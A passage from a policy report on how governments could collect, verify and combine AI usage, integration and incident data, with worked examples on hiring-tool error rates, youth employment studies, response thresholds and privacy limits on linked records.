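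For integration and usage data, what these projects study matters more than their terms. The assessors study how models behave and how companies develop them, including inside the company, where other routes provide little information. A health ministry could not learn from any of the three projects in the table how many hospitals depend on a model. A government could use the same arrangement to have its own officials check a host's customer records on site for that information. It would need a law, or at least a contract, that let the officials report their findings to the agency in full.

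### Checking the figures, and who pays

An agency that receives figures in a spreadsheet can't check them directly, as assessors on site can, so it needs other evidence. For example, it can compare volume with revenue. If a host reports 10 trillion tokens in a quarter at an average price of $3 per million tokens, it should have earned about $30 million. If its audited accounts show $60 million from the same service, the host has understated its volume, charged more than it said or counted other income. Free use and discounts would make the comparison less exact, but a twofold gap would still justify asking the host to explain it.

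Agencies can also check one company's figures against another's. If a host reports receiving 40 million requests a month from a software firm and the firm reports sending 10 million, at least one figure is wrong or the companies are counting different things. This check works only if the agency collects figures from both companies and defines a request the same way for each.

Such comparisons require one secure system that holds data from many competing companies. A leak would expose all of their data, so the agency should separate company names from volumes where it can, record who opens each file and release only totals. Officials who buy AI for the government should not see the data, because they could use a supplier's sales figures in negotiations. Inspecting records on each company's premises would reduce the risk of a leak, but officials could not easily match customer lists across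 hosts to count the firms that use AI.

The staff must also know what to ask for. Stein and colleagues recommend requesting one data point first, then analysing it to decide what to request next. They suggest that governments hire analysts, fund outside ones or do both. The team need not be large. METR's report on Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Examining six companies in the same depth twice a year would take about seven full-time staff.

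Hiring the right seven people could be difficult because AI companies want the same people. The Carnegie study of California's law by Singer and colleagues, which calls on the state to strengthen its system of outside assessment, reports that one author later joined Anthropic and an adviser joined OpenAI. Another author joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports.

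AI tools can save some labour. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search public documents alongside their own team for information on six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, mostly about how companies distribute their models and what happens after release. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its results.

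METR and Transluce take no payment from AI companies for their assessments, although the companies supply free computing. This arrangement leaves the two organizations more independent than charging a fee would, because they don't have to please a paying client. But donations may not fund enough assessors to check every large company regularly, and a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

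A levy would be more dependable. The Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms for their own supervision, but it caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its annual worldwide profit, so a platform that made a loss would pay nothing. AI developers can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money, so a levy on revenue would suit them better. Charging by inference volume would tie the fee to use, but it would also give hosts a reason to under-report the figure the agency most wants.

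## Combining the data to estimate risk and choose a response

Suppose an agency has collected data on two tools that screen job applications. Over a year it received 90 reports of qualified applicants whom tool A wrongly rejected, and 40 such reports for tool B. If the agency also knows that employers used tool A to score 3 million applications and tool B to score 400,000, it can calculate that tool B had the higher rate of reports, with 100 per million applications compared with 30 for tool A.

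Stein and colleagues use the term "interconnected" monitoring for linking integration, usage and incident data with each other, and then linking the results to specific measures against a risk.

### From a count to a rate

Neither ranking allows for incidents that nobody reports. The formula that does is:

true incident rate = reported incidents ÷ (share of incidents reported × amount of use)

Suppose applicants report a tenth of tool A's wrongful rejections and half of tool B's. The rates differ because most applicants rejected by tool A never learn why, while tool B's developer sends every rejected applicant an explanation and a complaint form.

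| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 90 | 40 |
| Applications scored | 3,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Reports per million applications | 30 | 100 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 900 | 80 |
| Estimated incidents per million applications | 300 | 200 |

Tool A is again the worse of the two. Tool B had a high rate of reports largely because its developer made it easy to complain, and an agency that relied on reports per million would have penalised Tool B for that.

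An employer choosing between the tools should compare the rates in the last row. An agency deciding which tool to investigate first may care more about the totals, because tool A wrongly rejected about 820 more people.

### How uncertain each number is

The number of reports comes from incident data, after investigators have removed duplicates and unfounded complaints. It varies by chance, so if tool B averages 40 reports a year, anything from about 28 to 52 in a given year would be normal.

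The agency can get the amount of use from the application developer's logs and check it against the model host's records. Even an exact count can mislead if it counts scores rather than applications. If tool A rescores every application whenever an employer changes the job description, so that each is scored three times on average, its 3 million scores represent only 1 million applications. Its rate of reports would then be 90 per million applications, rather than 30 per million scores.

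The share of incidents reported is the hardest number to find, because no one keeps a list of unreported incidents. The agency can estimate it from a second, independent list of cases. Suppose a legal advice charity has confirmed 50 wrongful rejections by tool A, and five of them also appear in the agency's files. The agency has then heard of about a tenth of tool A's wrongful rejections. If the charity has 20 cases for tool B and the agency knows of ten of them, the share for B is about half.

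With so few matches, the true share could be from about 4% to 21% for tool A and from 30% to 70% for tool B. The incident rate would be between 140 and 690 per million for A, and between 140 and 330 per million for B. The agency can't tell which tool has the higher rate, but both rates are much higher than the reports alone suggested. Both estimates may be too low, because people who go to a charity are probably more likely than others to complain to an agency.

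### Asking the people affected

Stein and colleagues also want governments to survey affected people, who may know things that no company has recorded. Statistical offices already run such surveys about work. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026), for example, uses a survey of working conditions to describe which workers use AI.

A general survey, like a field test, would include too few cases of a rare harm. If tool A wrongly rejects 300 applicants per million, a sample of 10,000 applicants would include about three such cases. A survey would work much better for common experiences, such as whether applicants knew that software had scored them and whether they could challenge the result.

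The agency could study the rare cases by surveying rejected applicants who met all the advertised requirements. If 100 of 1,000 respondents had been wrongly rejected, the agency could ask how many of them had complained. However, people angry enough to complain may also be more willing to answer the survey, which would make the reporting share look too high.

### What it takes to show that AI caused a harm

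Even an accurate rate does not show that the tool caused the rejections, because recruiters may have turned down similar applicants before they bought it. The agency would want to know whether wrongful rejections rose after employers began using the tool, and whether they rose less at similar employers without it. It would have to consider other explanations, such as a surge in applications. It would also need records that link the use of the tool to particular decisions.

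Stein and colleagues expect that combining the three kinds of data with economic statistics and surveys will let researchers infer causes. Research on AI and employment shows that this is difficult even with millions of records.

### Employment: three countries, three pictures

The American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

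*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined hires and departures in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they combined administrative records with a survey of firms' AI use, and hiring in the most exposed occupations fell by about 75,000 young people a year. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) looked at employment in general in Canada.

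| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Employment, ages 22 to 25 | Permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | Employment |
| Period | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | Nov 2022 to March 2026 | Nov 2022 to Dec 2025 |
| More exposed occupations | Down 11% | Down 28% | Generally grew |
| Less exposed occupations | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | Generally grew |

The American figures mean that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses.

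The larger French fall is in hires rather than jobs. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young employees, and 200 join and 200 leave each year. If hires fell by 28% and departures by 23%, 144 would join and 154 would leave, so the occupation would lose only ten people a year, or 1%. This may be why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

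Canadian results differ partly because a total for all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of the American sample. But age doesn't fully explain the difference. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that employment of Canadians aged 15 to 29 also grew over the past decade, regardless of their exposure to AI, and that businesses have been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a newer Statistics Canada study that came to that conclusion.

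### Testing the link between AI and jobs

The timing of weaker employment in AI-exposed occupations only partly fits AI as the cause. In the United States, exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, then fell back to about their 2018 and 2019 relative level by November 2022. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations then fell by roughly another 17 points compared with the least exposed fifth, which a simple return to normal would not explain. In Canada, the Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, three years before ChatGPT, mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get hired.

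Older workers provide a useful second comparison group, because a slump across software firms or call centres should have hurt experienced staff too, but they were not hurt. Comparing occupations is less reliable, because some workers in highly exposed jobs don't use AI and some in less exposed jobs do. In Statistics Canada figures quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 53.8% of workers in highly exposed jobs that AI tends to complement, such as medicine and engineering, used generative AI, compared with 14.2% in jobs with low exposure, such as skilled trades. Both groups therefore include users and non-users, which would make any effect harder to detect in a study that compares them.

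Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Before adjustment, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 points for the youngest workers. Adjusting for interest rates left the gap unchanged, adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9. The last result may mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has harmed young graduates' prospects. It may instead mean that AI is best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data are not sufficient to determine which explanation is right.

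Remote work may matter more in France, where the jobs easiest to do from home are also easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). Mehdi and Frenette list the pandemic recovery, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States as possible influences in Canada.

The results also depend on which employers are sampled. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. A Swedish study avoids this problem by using records of the entire workforce. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports the study's finding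 that, within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. The study attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

The evidence is weakest on the link between a firm's use of AI and its own hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched payrolls with Anthropic's statistics on Claude use by occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them, and not in those where they mainly used it to help with their own work. That pattern is hard to explain by interest rates, but it doesn't show that the employers who cut hiring were using AI.

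*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms gained employment after adopting earlier kinds of AI. Employment grew when firms used AI for purposes such as IT security and fell when they used it for administrative work. The study had data on individual firms, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it first, their growth could hide the jobs it replaces. Firms that don't use AI, which are needed for comparison, are also becoming scarce. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026.

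Integration data could help here if AI companies told a statistical office when each business customer started paying. The office could match those dates to payroll records and compare firms that adopted AI in 2025 with similar firms that adopted it in 2026, during the year when only the first group had it. Because both groups chose to adopt AI, they should be more alike than adopters and firms that never adopt it. The starting dates would still be imprecise, because firms can use free accounts before they start paying.

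Together, the American, French and Swedish studies are good evidence that young people have found it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. They are weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, and the Canadian results are a reason not to assume that it is. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest.

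The amount of causal evidence a government needs depends on what it intends to do. Help with finding a first job would benefit young people whether AI, interest rates or the pandemic had reduced hiring, so a government could offer it before establishing the cause. A tax on automation would make sense only if automation were a substantial cause.

### Deciding in advance what evidence is enough

An agency should set its thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to excuse a popular product or make an example of an unpopular one. For the recruitment tools, it might decide that more than 100 wrongful rejections per million applications is unacceptable, and publish rules like these:

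| Response | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| No action beyond routine monitoring | The whole estimated range is below 100 per million |
| Warning to employers | Part of the range is above 100, or tests cannot reproduce the fault |
| Changed safeguard | The whole range is above 100 and tests reproduce the fault |
| Restricted use | The fault persists after the developer has tried to fix it |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm continues despite the restriction, and the likely replacement is safer |

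Warnings take little effort to issue and are easy to reverse, so they need less evidence than a withdrawal. The amount of evidence needed should also depend on how serious the harm is and whether it can be undone. An employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant, but an agency responsible for software that calculates drug doses might suspend it after one suspicious death and investigate afterwards.

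The estimated ranges for tools A and B both start at 140 per million, above the limit, so the agency has grounds to act on both without knowing which is worse. To look for a cause, it could have auditors submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. Suppose tool A gives lower scores to CVs with an employment gap, while tests of tool B find nothing. The agency would require a recruiter to read every CV with a gap before tool A's users could reject it. It would send employers using tool B a warning, since the cause might lie in how they set their own requirements.

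If the change to tool A failed, the agency could let employers use the tool to sort applications but not to reject anyone. Before withdrawing it altogether, the agency would need to know how well recruiters perform without it. If recruiters wrongly reject 500 people per million and the tool wrongly rejects 300, withdrawing it would leave applicants worse off.

The agency also has to check whether its response worked. As with closed accounts, the number of reports alone can mislead. If the new safeguard halved tool A's incidents while publicity doubled the share that people report, the agency would still receive 90 reports a year. It would have to estimate the reporting share again, or repeat the test with paired CVs, to detect the improvement.

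### Choosing data by starting from a decision

Companies hold far more data than an agency can use. The agency can choose what to collect by starting with a decision it may have to make, then identifying which finding would change that decision, which figure would establish that finding, who holds the figure, and how precise it has to be. The agency should not ask for a figure if no plausible value would change the decision.

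Suppose a labour regulator has to decide whether software may reject job applicants without a person reading their applications. It would want to know how often this happens, how often the software is wrong, and whether human review corrects the mistakes. It could start with six requests.

| Data | Holder | Frequency | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications scored and rejected | Application developer | Quarterly | Totals by product and model version |
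| Whether the product can send rejections itself | Application developer | Yearly and after a change | Yes or no for each product |
| Rejections that a person reviewed, and those reversed | A random sample of employers | Quarterly | Totals by product |
| Confirmed wrongful rejections | Employers and application developers | Monthly | One entry per case, without names |
| Requests from recruitment products | Model host | Quarterly | Totals by customer and model |
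| Applicants' awareness of the software and their complaints | Statistical office, through a survey | Yearly | National totals by age and sex |

The second row adapts a suggestion from Stein and colleagues, who propose asking how far applications can use tools such as a web browser, as a sign of how independently the applications can act. They note that companies may regard the specific tools as trade secrets, but a yes-or-no answer would reveal little about them. Governments can use the host's figures to check the developers' totals and see which products share a model.

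If employers report that people review nearly all of the software's rejections, a ban on unreviewed ones would cost little but have little effect. If reviewers reverse only one rejection in 10,000, the regulator should find out whether the software is very accurate or the reviewers are simply approving its choices. Mixing a few hundred applications with known correct answers in with the real ones would help show which is true.

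The list leaves out token counts, minutes of downtime and the text of CVs, because none of them would affect this decision. A regulator worried that employers could not hire at all during an outage would need the downtime figures. After two or three quarters, the regulator should drop any item it has not used and add any that the first answers showed to be missing.

### The danger of linked records

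A government could link tool A's logs with individual tax records to see whether the people it rejected found work, and at what pay. This would be strong evidence about the harm, but it would also create a file on millions of job seekers, containing their career histories, the tool's assessments of them and their later income. Other agencies would soon see uses for it, such as checking whether people on unemployment benefits had applied for enough jobs. Adding chatbot conversations to the file would be worse still, since people discuss their health, politics and relationships in them.

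Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They also suggest separate approaches for industrial and consumer products. An agency could collect more data about software that runs a power station, because its logs contain little about anyone's private life. For consumer chatbots, it could monitor less and rely more on field tests. Where governments share usage data, Stein and colleagues want the agreements to be transparent to users and as few staff as possible to see personal information.

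Governments can avoid creating a file on each person by linking only group totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this when they matched Claude use to payrolls by occupation, so nobody had to connect a worker to a conversation. But a pattern between groups may not hold for the people in them. Suppose software screens 80% of applicants in one city and 20% in another, and employers reject 60% of applicants in the first city and 40% in the second. The software appears to increase rejections, but the city totals don't show whether employers in each city reject screened applicants more often than unscreened ones. If they reject both equally often, the difference between the cities must come from something else, such as a shortage of jobs in the first city.

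Often the agency can solve the problem by asking for finer totals. If employers in each city reported rejections separately for screened and unscreened applicants, the false pattern would disappear without any company sharing names. Linking data by employer, as in the comparison of early and late adopters, is another compromise, although data on a firm with only two young employees would reveal a lot about both of them. The statistical office could do the matching itself, combine data from small firms before publishing, and delete the matched file when the study ends.

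Some questions require individual records, such as whether wrongly rejected applicants are still earning less five years later. To answer them, the office could link records for a random sample of a few thousand people, preferably with their consent, under a law that forbids using the file to make decisions about them. The regulator deciding on unreviewed rejections does not need such records, because it can get every item on its list as a total, a survey result or a case without a name.
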